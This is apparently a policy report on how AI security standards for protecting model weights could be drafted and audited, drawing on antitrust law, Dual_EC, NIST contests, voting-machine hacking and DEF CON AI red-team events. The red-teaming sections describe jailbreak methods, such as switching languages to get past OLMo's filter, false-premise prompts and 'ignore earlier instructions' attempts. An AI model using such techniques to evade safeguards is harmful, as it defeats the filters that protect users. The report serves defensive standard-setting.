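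Two Supreme Court cases show the limits on how participants may influence private standards. In *Allied Tube* (1988), steel producers had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Court refused to treat the campaign as protected lobbying, even though many governments adopt the association's code as law. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Court held an engineering society liable after volunteers used the society's name to suggest that a competitor's boiler device was unsafe.

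A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government of its work can owe only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, a body needs an open process with balanced interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. The law does not protect the companies taking part, or exchanges of cost information that the standard does not reasonably require. AI companies that want to show how expensive a control is should probably give the figures to a neutral party such as NIST, which can publish an average.

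In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

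A shared security standard should be much easier to defend against an antitrust claim than a shared slowdown. A rule that companies must encrypt stored weights takes nothing away from customers. But some controls would slow research, and a plaintiff could describe the isolated network that the SL5 drafters propose as a disguised agreement to slow down. The best defence would be a public process in which each control counters a specific attack and each company decides for itself whether to adopt the standard. An antitrust exemption seems more useful for private talks between chief executives than for drafting a standard, and it would remove a reason to keep the drafting open.

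### What governments can add

For their 2025 study, Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity community from January to March that year. They asked which of RAND's recommended safeguards were hardest for AI companies to implement and where the government could offer something unique. Their proposals cover setting standards, sharing intelligence and lending technical expertise.

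The government can bring competitors together to work on standards and ask for public comment on the results. Mitch and colleagues want NIST to lead and to start with what existing documents leave out. They compared the 126 safeguards in RAND's levels 2 to 4 with five existing sets of requirements and found that several had no detailed standard. These included decoy systems that lure intruders, monitoring of every interaction with the model weights, and vetting of investors. Some need pilot projects first because nobody has tried them at the scale of a leading company's data centres.

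Government intelligence about foreign attackers can be strategic (who wants the weights and how badly), operational (how a particular campaign works) or tactical (a malicious address to block today). One industry expert complained that the government concentrates on tactical data, which companies can often get themselves, and provides too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. Strategic assessments would also help drafters more than tactical data, because they help in deciding which class of attacker a control should stop.

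Interviewees also found some government information irrelevant or impossible to act on, and were confused by the number of agencies. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* illustrates the second problem, since even the Treasury has one office that shares threat information with banks and another that runs its own internal security. Mitch and colleagues propose giving AI companies a single point of contact. They also propose clearing selected employees to read secret reports, or removing the sensitive details so that more people could read them. Cleared employees can have fuller discussions but can't share the information with most colleagues. The complaints seem to rest largely on one interview, so the problems are plausible but may not be common.

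Mitch and colleagues also propose that the NSA and CISA attack AI companies' defences by agreement, as they already do free of charge for defence contractors. These tests would help drafters learn whether a control stops the methods states use. For staff vetting, they suggest opening existing screening programmes, such as the one for transport workers, to AI companies. A company can check references and criminal records itself, but it cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign spy agency.

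The government is also a large customer, and it can refuse to buy AI from companies that lack certain safeguards. This would give a standard some force without a new law, although developers could decline the business if they found the terms too strict.

### The Dual_EC random number generator

A government agency can also use a standard against the people who rely on it. The best-known case is Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers for encryption. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so anyone who can predict the generator's output can usually read messages encrypted with keys made from it.

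The NSA promoted Dual_EC in American and international standards committees in the early 2000s, and NIST included it in a standard in 2006. The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that one can add together under special rules. Multiplying a point by a large whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The standard specified two points, *P* and *Q*, without explaining how anyone had chosen *Q*. The generator works as follows:

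1. It starts with a secret number *s*.
2. It multiplies *Q* by *s*, takes the first coordinate of the result, removes 16 of its 256 bits and outputs the rest.
3. It multiplies *P* by *s*. The first coordinate of that result becomes the next secret number.

Now suppose someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. After seeing one output, they can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits to recover the point *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which contains the next secret number. They can use a second output to check which guess was right, and then predict everything the generator produces. Working out *d* from the published points is practically impossible, but whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first.

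By 2006 cryptographers had found other faults in the generator, which was also far slower than the alternatives. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed publicly how a secret *d* would work, without accusing anyone of having one. NIST kept the generator in its standard. Users could generate their own points, but products that needed federal certification had to use the published ones.

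In September 2013 the New York Times reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had inserted a weakness into a 2006 standard and become its sole editor. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC and reopened the standard for comment. It removed Dual_EC from a new draft in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015. Reuters had meanwhile reported that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. Nobody outside the NSA has published *d*, so the case rests on the mathematics and the leaked documents, which together are very hard to explain innocently.

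The design also endangered people the NSA was supposed to protect. In December 2015 the equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that somebody had replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one, which would let whoever chose it decrypt traffic passing through the firewalls.

The process was partly open, and outsiders found the problem, but NIST lacked the independence, or perhaps the confidence, to overrule the NSA, which had the most expertise. In 2014, outside reviewers told NIST to strengthen its own cryptographic staff so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST has also chosen encryption methods through open contests, which make it harder to introduce a hidden weakness.

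Drafters of AI security standards can sometimes accept a government agency's secret reason for an extra safeguard, ideally after outsiders with security clearances have checked it, but they should never accept an unexplained design. If an agency says, without giving reasons, that companies need a second encryption device on every link, the worst likely result is wasted money. If it also specifies which device, it could leave itself a way in.

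### Changing priorities and thin staffing

Another worry is that governments change their minds. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) writes that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, the vice president was praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them by the end of September.

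In August, five Democratic senators complained that oversight was unpredictable and that the standards for judging a model's risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). As opposition politicians, they had an interest in complaining, but the lack of published rules is not in dispute. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the administration had still not released its framework for AI models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Without seeing the framework, companies cannot plan buildings or chips around it.

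The testing centre that would do much of the technical work has also come under pressure. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) belongs to the Commerce Department and evaluates AI models. A letter from Sen. Budd's office (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report from June that the White House had reined in the centre. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator that answers to politicians may hesitate to publish bad results about a company they favour.

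Agencies also need enough staff. In May 2026, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reported that CISA's resources were shrinking and its role had diminished. Former officials and industry leaders feared that the agency could no longer help utilities and banks prepare for attacks that use AI. A standard that depended on CISA to test every AI company each year would be hard to carry out with a smaller staff.

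### The White House task force and the senators' letters

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", following a meeting with AI company leaders the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, civil society groups and critical infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it.

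Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days, until mid-February 2027 if the period began that day. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of and accountability for models. That is a lot to cover in four months, and the result is more likely to be recommendations than a list of controls.

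CISA has been missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA has long-standing contacts at power companies and hospitals, and it co-wrote the October practices on AI agents. An intelligence chief has better access to information about foreign attackers, but hackers and foreign companies may be less willing to share their findings with one.

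On 13 October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. They asked NIST and CAISSI to speed up work on measurable standards for advanced AI. They wanted the standards to cover the places where companies develop, train and test models, including protection against agents that escape. The senators also wanted enough money and expertise for CAISSI, testing at the national laboratories, and a wider range of outside testers, including universities and independent research organisations.

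A second letter on 17 November, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), is closer to Braun's proposal. Cantwell and Rounds asked the task force to convene AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators, NIST, CISA and the national laboratories. They wanted NIST to work with industry, academic researchers and "independent security experts" to write standards for AI tools used in cyber defence, which would involve all four of Braun's groups, counting NIST as government.

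The senators also asked NIST to lead on standards for the agents that do this defensive work, covering test environments, permissions and monitoring. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the agents' behaviour and audit the organisations' controls. These standards would be narrower than Braun's because they do not focus on protecting the weights of leading models. The letters have no legal force either, but they show that senators from both parties support auditable standards. The senators also named an agency to lead the drafting, which Braun did not do.

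### Who should do what

The following division would use what companies and governments know while limiting the damage that either could do:

| Task | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Convening the group | No, since they could exclude rivals | NIST, under published rules |
| Describing threats | Report incidents and near-misses | Share intelligence, with reasons where possible |
| Drafting controls | Propose wording and test it in practice | Propose goals, and explain any design in public |
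| Estimating costs | Supply records of trials to a neutral party | Check and publish the averages |
| Approving the text | A minority of votes | A minority of votes, with none for a body that will enforce the standard |
| Testing defences | Give testers access | Imitate attacks by hostile states |
| Vetting staff | Interview applicants and check references | Search official records |

Companies and government together should also have less than half the votes, so that academics and hackers can affect the outcome. The restriction on enforcers is more debatable, because an agency that will enforce a standard knows a lot about what it can check. But it should be able to explain that without voting on its own powers.

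Many consumer and AI safety groups would give companies a smaller role than this. They want the government to set binding requirements itself, since companies have a stake in keeping the requirements weak. Mitch and colleagues partly support this view because they expect a voluntary, industry-run scheme to have weaker requirements. But they also warn that officials may lack the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving technology, and that companies may do the bare minimum if they feel no ownership of the rules. The administration's stated preference for cooperation is more favorable to companies.

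In the second *Almanack*, hackers instead called for non-governmental standards bodies that people trust worldwide. Dual_EC is a good argument for this, especially with foreign buyers. But a body with no government help would still struggle to write controls for RAND's levels 4 and 5, because much of what states do never becomes public. It could probably manage levels 2 and 3, where the attacks are better known.

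## What academics and hackers bring to the drafting

Academics and hackers are useful to drafters mainly because they try to break what other people have built and usually benefit from announcing their successes. NIST has made such attempts part of how it chooses cryptographic standards. Hackers have mostly influenced standards from outside the drafting process, and their first attempts to test AI in public showed that such testing needs a lot of organisation.

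### How NIST chooses encryption methods in public

In 1997 the US government's standard cipher dated from the 1970s, and its keys had become short enough for an attacker to find by trying them all. NIST could have asked the NSA for a replacement. Instead it held an open contest for what became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES):

1. NIST published draft requirements in January 1997, discussed them in public and issued the final call in September. Candidates had to encrypt blocks of 128 bits with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and anyone had to be able to use the winner without paying royalties.
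2. Designers submitted full specifications, working code and their own analysis of possible attacks. NIST accepted 15 candidates and announced them in August 1998.
3. Cryptographers around the world attacked the candidates. Rival designers had the strongest motive, and some of them helped to break Deutsche Telekom's entry at the very conference where its designers presented it.
4. In August 1999 NIST cut the field to five and gave its reasons. The second round also compared how well each cipher ran on different hardware.
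5. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It took comments on a draft and published the standard in November 2001.

The process was formally a consultation, because NIST made the decisions itself. But anyone could read the attacks and check NIST's reasons, which would have made a bad choice hard to defend. Users of Dual_EC never got a comparable explanation of where its constants came from.

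A later contest, for methods that resist attack by quantum computers, shows why attackers need plenty of time. NIST accepted 69 submissions in late 2017 and had cut them to 15 by 2020. In early July 2022 it chose four to standardise and kept four others under study, including SIKE. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke SIKE.

In SIKE, two people each take a secret walk through a huge network of elliptic curves and publish the curve where they end up. The walk seems very hard to work out from that curve alone. But to arrive at a shared key, both people must also publish where their walks send a few extra points. Castryck and Decru used those points and a theorem from 1997 to test guesses about a small part of the walk at a time. A correct guess produced a geometric object that split into two simpler ones, and a wrong guess almost never did.

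In the smallest version of SIKE, one of the walks has 3^137 possibilities, a 66-digit number, but someone who can check the walk piece by piece needs roughly a few hundred tests. The attack took about 62 minutes on a single core of an ordinary processor.

Experts had studied the idea behind SIKE for 11 years without noticing the problem. NIST had not yet adopted SIKE, so there was no standard to withdraw.

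### What AI security can borrow from cryptography

A cipher contest depends on a precise definition of failure that doesn't require anyone to decide whether a message was harmful. In a common definition, an attacker picks two messages, receives one of them encrypted and has to say which it is. Guessing is right half the time, so if the attacker is right with probability *p*, the advantage over guessing is |*p* − ½|. The cipher fails if anyone can gain a noticeable advantage with less computing than its designers said an attack would need.

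Language models have no equivalent. Whether an explanation of how a poison works counts as a failure depends on who asked, what they intend and how much of it they could have found in a library.

Some infrastructure controls are much closer to ciphers. A cap on outgoing data fails if somebody gets data out faster than the cap allows. NIST could therefore run contests for the devices that enforce the cap, or for chips that protect weights while a model runs. Companies would not have to reveal much, because drafters can require a device, like a well-designed cipher, to stay secure even if the attacker knows everything except the key.

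A contest to find defences for model behaviour might end with every entry broken, as Nasr and colleagues' attacks on published defences suggest. Staff vetting is unsuitable for a contest because outside researchers cannot test it.

Contests are also slow. AES took almost five years, and NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, nearly eight years after its call for submissions. A first list of AI controls has to come out sooner than that. Contests make the most sense for equipment that companies will keep for years, where a mistake would be expensive to correct.

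### The Voting Village

Braun has already seen hackers affect public policy on security. In 2017 he helped found the Voting Village, a room at DEF CON where anyone could take apart American voting equipment. A copyright exemption for security research, in effect since the year before, made this legally safer. The organisers provided more than 25 pieces of equipment, and by the end of the conference participants had breached every one in some way. Carsten Schürmann, an academic from Copenhagen, took over one machine by Wi-Fi through a flaw that had been public since 2003.

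Virginia officials ordered new tests within weeks of the conference, and in September the state elections board withdrew approval from all paperless touchscreen machines, two months before an election for governor.

The effect on federal standards is harder to trace. In February 2021 the Election Assistance Commission adopted version 2.0 of its voluntary guidelines for voting systems. The guidelines bar wireless connections and require that an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in a result, which usually means keeping paper records. Both rules address weaknesses that hackers had demonstrated. Academics had proposed the rule on software faults in 2006, and work on the new guidelines began before the first Village. The hackers did not invent the rules, but they probably made them harder to oppose.

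Vendors and election officials objected strongly. In 2018 Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the largest American vendor, told senators that forums open to anonymous hackers could help foreign spies. The National Association of Secretaries of State complained that unlimited physical access to machines, most of them no longer in use, did not resemble a real election. The complaint was partly fair, since voters do not get long, unsupervised access to a machine. But the results showed what a dishonest insider could do, and some of the models were still in service.

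The vendors later became more open. ES&S published a policy for receiving flaw reports in 2020, and in 2023 three vendors let vetted researchers test current equipment at an industry-organised forum. Hackers still found new vulnerabilities in several widely used voting machines in 2024, according to DEF CON Franklin. If AI companies take as long to accept outside scrutiny, an open drafting group will need rules for testing from the start.

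### Two public tests of AI models

The first Generative Red Team event, at DEF CON in August 2023, almost didn't happen. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* reports that AI companies lost interest after the release of ChatGPT, when people were posting its failures online every day. The companies' technical staff understood the idea, but their lawyers and communications teams did not. By the end of January 2023, the organisers had decided to cancel. A trial with 30 students in March and support from the White House brought the companies back, on condition that the models were anonymous and disclosure was delayed by six months.

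Participants in the Generative Red Team Challenge had 50 minutes with eight unlabelled models. They chose challenges from a board, and one was to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. A single conversation in which a model misbehaved was enough to score. According to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, 2,244 people took part and graders accepted 2,702 of their 6,384 submissions.

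ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that hackers succeeded in 76% of attempts to get faulty mathematics from a model, but in only 20% of attempts to get one to excuse human rights violations. Telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question with a false premise, such as why Qatar is the world's biggest iron producer, worked far better, and an ordinary user could easily do that by accident.

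The DEF CON 31 red-teaming results were much less informative about which safeguards work. The data did not identify the vendors, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) notes that some vendors supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with extra safety layers. Kasten's *AI Needs Wizards* adds that some models had deliberately weakened features. There were also practical failures. An early login fault used up people's registration codes before they had accounts, and the fix put passwords into web addresses, so the passwords ended up in the organisers' logs.

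The second event, GRT2, took place in August 2024 and had a single target, the open model OLMo together with its separate filter, WildGuard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' point of view. Participants had to show that the system departed from its model card, which states what a model should and should not do. The organisers deliberately made the card's claims impossibly ambitious.

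| | 2023 event | 2024 event (GRT2) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 | 495 |
| Target | Eight anonymous models | One named model and its filter |
| What counted | One bad conversation | Statistical evidence against the model card, with small awards for single examples |
| Reward | Graphics processors for the winners | Bounties, mostly $50 or $500 |
| Output | 2,702 accepted submissions | 200 reports and a revised model card |
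| Main weakness | Nobody could compare the safeguards | Judging by hand, with rules that changed overnight |

The statistical requirement is an improvement. In an account published by CSET, its research fellow Colin Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for best single submission, cites the card's claim that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. One bad answer does not refute this claim, which allows for 5 in every 100. But 10 bad answers to 100 such questions would be hard to attribute to chance, because a model that refused exactly 95% would give at least that many less than 3% of the time.

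The tester also has to select the questions fairly. A tester who asked 1,000 questions and reported only the worst 100 could discredit almost any model. The organisers guarded against this by logging every prompt and answer.

Shea-Blymyer won by asking OLMo about laws that do not exist. The model summarised an invented Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation" and gave it a bill number. After 20 such prompts, the judges accepted the flaw and added a warning about professional advice to the model card. The warning helps careful users, but the model would still invent laws. A standard that let companies respond to every successful attack by promising less would make their documents more accurate without making their products safer. McGregor and colleagues, however, expected later versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the jailbreaks that participants found.

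The organisers openly acknowledged problems, including planning everything in three months and using four separate pieces of software. While processing the reports, the judges discovered that WildGuard was connected more permissively than expected. When it detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Participants had therefore attacked a weaker system than the organisers intended.

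Pay also caused problems. The judges introduced $50 awards for single examples to keep people interested, but participants began to mass-produce jailbreaks, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer found the changes frustrating but kept going, learned to show systematic failures and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues put the total paid at $7,400, while DEF CON Franklin reports $7,850 shared among 48 people, an average of about $164 each.

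*We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, an essay by one of the organisers, considers scale the biggest problem, because a company could not sort thousands of reports by hand, and any one of them may expose a fault in the model, in the test behind a claim or in the model card. The essay proposes a shared list of uses and restrictions, each with its own tests. A company would select from the list those its model supports. The first *Almanack* shares NIST's Vassilev's goal of making attacks expensive, and adds that no break should work for long.

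### Reporting flaws after the event is over

Someone who finds a flaw in a model may not know where to send it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same attack might work on several companies' models.

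They propose a single open-source form for reporting flaws. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. For other flaws, the form shows only the relevant questions, six of which are compulsory. It then produces a machine-readable report, which the person can keep or send to several developers, agencies and databases at once.

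FLARE-AI helps people write flaw reports and delivers them. Unlike CVE, the catalogue of software flaws, it stores nothing by default and does not decide whether a flaw is real. In CVE, authorised organisations give each accepted vulnerability a public number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. FLARE-AI also differs in accepting problems that involve no attacker, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice.

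Ordinary bugs in AI software still suit the older system. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reported ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, including critical memory-safety flaws. Programmers can identify the faulty version and fix it. A model that gives a bad answer 4% of the time suits that system less well, especially if the company runs it remotely and changes it without telling anyone.

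There is little evidence so far that FLARE-AI works. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, and some of the security researchers among them used prototypes to report real flaws they had found. They noticed unclear terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team corrected. Nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. The design looks sensible, but a form cannot make a company respond, so a standard would still need deadlines for acknowledging and fixing flaws.

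### What hackers need in order to take part

Hackers first need access to a system worth testing. The organisers of both DEF CON events arranged this, so participants could try to misuse the models without breaking any company's terms. GRT2 participants still lacked some tools that real attackers use, such as programs that generate and refine thousands of prompts. In a drafting process, access might mean a test installation with dummy weights and enough documentation to check whether it is set up correctly.

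Hackers also need reasonable pay. *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance* (Goldman, 2024) contrasted the small AI bug bounties at DEF CON in 2024 with another contest there that offered millions in prizes. Public credit also matters, because a freelance hacker's next job may depend on it. Bugcrowd, the platform that handled the reports at GRT2, gives people with a good record access to more programmes, and McGregor and colleagues found that this motivated participants.

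Academics and hackers who test AI systems have weak legal protection. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. It also covers only research into security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for bias. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI, reasoning that the main obstacles, such as companies closing researchers' accounts, did not come from the law the exemption would apply to.

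Congress seems unlikely to change the CFAA soon. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department prosecutor who spent years working on reform, came to that conclusion in a talk covered in *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas* (Whittaker, 2026).

Company policies fill only part of the gap, so a researcher may have permission to report a stolen password but not a jailbreak. Among the AI bounty programmes that Longpre and colleagues describe, Anthropic's model safety programme was open only by invitation, and Google sent reports of harmful content to a separate channel outside its bounty programme. Many programmes exclude bias and misinformation.

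Without waiting for Congress, a drafting group could require each company to publish a promise not to sue or ban good-faith testers and to state which systems the promise covers. An auditor could check this as easily as CISA checks federal agencies' disclosure policies. The promise would not bind a prosecutor, but express permission from the company would make a charge of unauthorised access much harder to sustain.

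### Is public red teaming mostly for show?

Some academics think red teaming reassures people more than it protects them. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, note that even a simple program can have too many possible paths to test, so testers can only sample some and predict how the rest will behave. The same is true of a language model, so no number of tests can guarantee that it is safe. In their view, companies use testing and announcements about safety research to manage public unease about the lack of a guarantee. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) similarly argues that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre.

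Another weakness of public events is that the public can evaluate systems that companies have already built but has no influence on those still in development. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found this by interviewing 26 people and observing three events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025).

The criticism fits the 2023 event fairly well. That event had White House publicity, anonymous models and a six-month delay, and no company had to fix anything. The criticism fits GRT2 less well, because the judges had to answer each report and changed the model card. Neither event could show that a model was safe, but hackers who help with drafting would instead be looking for controls that do not work. One convincing failure is enough to prove that a control needs changing.

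The people who come to Las Vegas are also unrepresentative. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) calls current red teaming mostly Western-focused. Singapore responded with its own challenge, in which over 350 participants from nine countries tested four models for bias in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

GRT2 suggests that this matters for security as well as bias, even though a thief has more in common with a hacker than with the average user. Shea-Blymyer first got past OLMo's filter by asking in Japanese for a Python program and requesting the answer in Korean. The judges then limited submissions to English because they had trouble grading other languages. This was understandable in a two-day contest, but a drafting group should pay for testers and judges who know several languages, because real attackers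 will use whatever language works.

### Does openness help attackers?

The voting machine vendors' fear also applies to AI. McGregor and colleagues accept that a published flaw can guide attackers before anyone has fixed it. If the flaw is in a model whose weights are public, the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Longpre and colleagues add that a central store of flaw reports would be a target for thieves, which is a good argument for their decision to store nothing by default.

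Secrecy also does harm, because a customer who does not know about a flaw cannot take precautions, and another company may repeat the mistake. The usual compromise is to tell the developer first and publish later. Drafters could announce at once that a draft control had failed but withhold the method until companies had dealt with it. They would need longer delays for chips and buildings than for software. They should also set an end date, or a company could keep an embarrassing failure secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

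### When AI systems find the flaws

AI has changed what hackers can offer. In the 2024 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 22 deliberately planted flaws and fixed 15 of them, according to DEF CON Franklin. One team's system also found a real, unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. A year later, researchers at DEF CON showed AI agents finding previously unknown vulnerabilities, the Harris School of Public Policy reported. By August 2026, some feared that AI would reveal more vulnerabilities than people could repair, according to S&P Global's *Black Hat and DEF CON Security Conferences* (2026). Geller's *How AI anxieties dominated the summer’s big cybersecurity conference* (2026) also reported anxiety about the CVE programme and autonomous hacking.

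Repair has not kept up with the discovery of flaws. In research presented this summer by the security company 1Password, only 26% of patches written by language models fully fixed the flaw without changing the program's intended behavior, according to Forrester's *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* (2026). More than half left at least one way to attack, introduced a new vulnerability, or both.

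Hackers' independence is now a better reason to include them than their numbers, at least for ordinary software bugs, because a company can run thousands of AI agents instead of recruiting a crowd. A company can also choose not to run an AI system against a control it favours, or not to publish the result. Hackers will want AI tools too, but companies restrict their best hacking models to vetted professionals. A drafting group should secure access to these models for its testers, or the companies will have much better tools than the people examining them.

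The group would also need to avoid getting more reports than its judges can review. If a judge spends 30 minutes on each, 200 reports take 100 hours, but 20,000 would take one person about five years. GRT2 had this problem on a small scale with its $50 jailbreaks. The judges could require every report to include a test that runs automatically and reject any report whose test fails. A person would still have to decide whether the flaws in the remaining reports matter.

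### A right to break a draft control

Committee seats suit people whose employers pay them to attend meetings, so hackers would probably contribute more if they also had the right to attack each control before the group adopted it. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a similar test of a safeguard. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to find a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that would get past its new filters on eight questions about dangerous weapons. Anthropic reported that four participants got past the filters on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Invited hackers had found no universal jailbreak in about 3,000 hours of testing an earlier version, although that version also refused too many harmless requests.

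For a standard, the procedure could work as follows (the numbers are only illustrations):

1. The drafters publish the control, the class of attacker it should stop, the auditor's test and a definition of failure.
2. For 60 days, anyone who registers may attack it. Where equipment is involved, the group provides a test installation, and its owner promises in writing not to sue.
3. A successful report shows either that an attacker can defeat the safeguard, or that a company could pass the audit and remain unprotected.
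4. A panel of academics and hackers with no stake in the control judges the reports. It pays $5,000 for a serious failure and $500 for a smaller one, and names the finder if the finder agrees.
5. The drafters must fix the control, withdraw it or publish their reasons for rejecting the report. If they respond by weakening what the control promises, the full group has to vote on the change.
6. A revised control gets one further attack period of 30 days, and then the group decides.

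The second kind of failure in step 3 may be more valuable. Shea-Blymyer won at GRT2 after realising that the real target was the model card. Similarly, a hacker could find the shared-component gap in the SL5 rule on encryption devices just by reading the text. Reading the text also works for controls on staff and buildings, which outsiders can't safely attack.

The bounties would cost a modest $480,000 if freelancers found two serious failures and four smaller ones in each of 40 controls. They could do the work in their own time, without weekly calls like those in NTIA's process on software components.

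Hackers could not delay the standard forever by finding one more problem, as companies might fear, because there would be at most two attack periods and the drafters could adopt a control over hackers' objections as long as they explained why. SIKE is a reminder that 90 days without a successful attack proves little. The right to report failures should therefore continue after adoption, with the same panel and the same duty to answer.

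## Who checks compliance, and whether passing means being secure

Even a control that has survived months of attack by hackers protects only the companies that implement and maintain it. Braun's fourth premise is that outsiders can check whether companies do this. The payment card industry has tried such checks for two decades, using a list much like the one he wants, with mixed results.

### Five kinds of assurance

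Suppose a standard requires AI companies to cut off a departing employee's access to model weights within one hour.

In self-attestation, the company's head of security signs a statement that the company meets the rule. This costs almost nothing, but it is only as reliable as the person who signs. In an audit, an independent assessor takes the payroll list of everyone who left in the past year, picks 30 of them, and compares their leaving times with the access logs. In certification, a certifying body reads the assessor's report and issues a dated certificate, which it can withdraw. Customers can rely on the certificate instead of auditing the company themselves, but few see the assessor's report.

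In accreditation, another body confirms that the audit firm's staff can interpret access logs and that the firm has no stake in the result. It may also repeat some of the firm's work. In continuous monitoring, software compares the payroll with the access list every few minutes and reports late removals to someone outside the company. It would catch a lapse that the assessor's sample of 30 missed, but it covers only what software can read, and a dishonest company could give it false records.

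Mitch and colleagues outline an industry-run certification for AI developers that would combine a self-assessment, an outside audit, a committee review, a listing on a public register and continuous monitoring, in that order.

### How the card brands made merchants follow a list

By the early 2000s thieves could steal card numbers in bulk from shops' computers. The shops bore little of the cost, because banks usually refunded the customers and replaced the cards. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB each had their own security rules, so a shop that accepted several brands had to follow several sets of rules. In 2004 the brands agreed on a common Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and in 2006 they set up a council to maintain it.

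The standard covers every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Quick Reference Guide* (2022) gives 12 requirements, which in plain terms are:

1. Maintain firewalls and other network security controls.
2. Configure every system securely.
3. Protect stored account data.
4. Encrypt card data sent over public networks.
5. Protect systems from malicious software.
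6. Develop and maintain secure software.
7. Restrict card data to people whose work requires it.
8. Identify users and verify who they are.
9. Restrict physical access to card data.
10. Log and monitor all access.
11. Test security regularly.
12. Support all of this with policies and programmes.

Like the CIS Controls, these are headings with more specific items beneath them. The current version, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), includes testing procedures as well as requirements. Verizon, which runs a large assessment business, counts 11 updates in about two decades.

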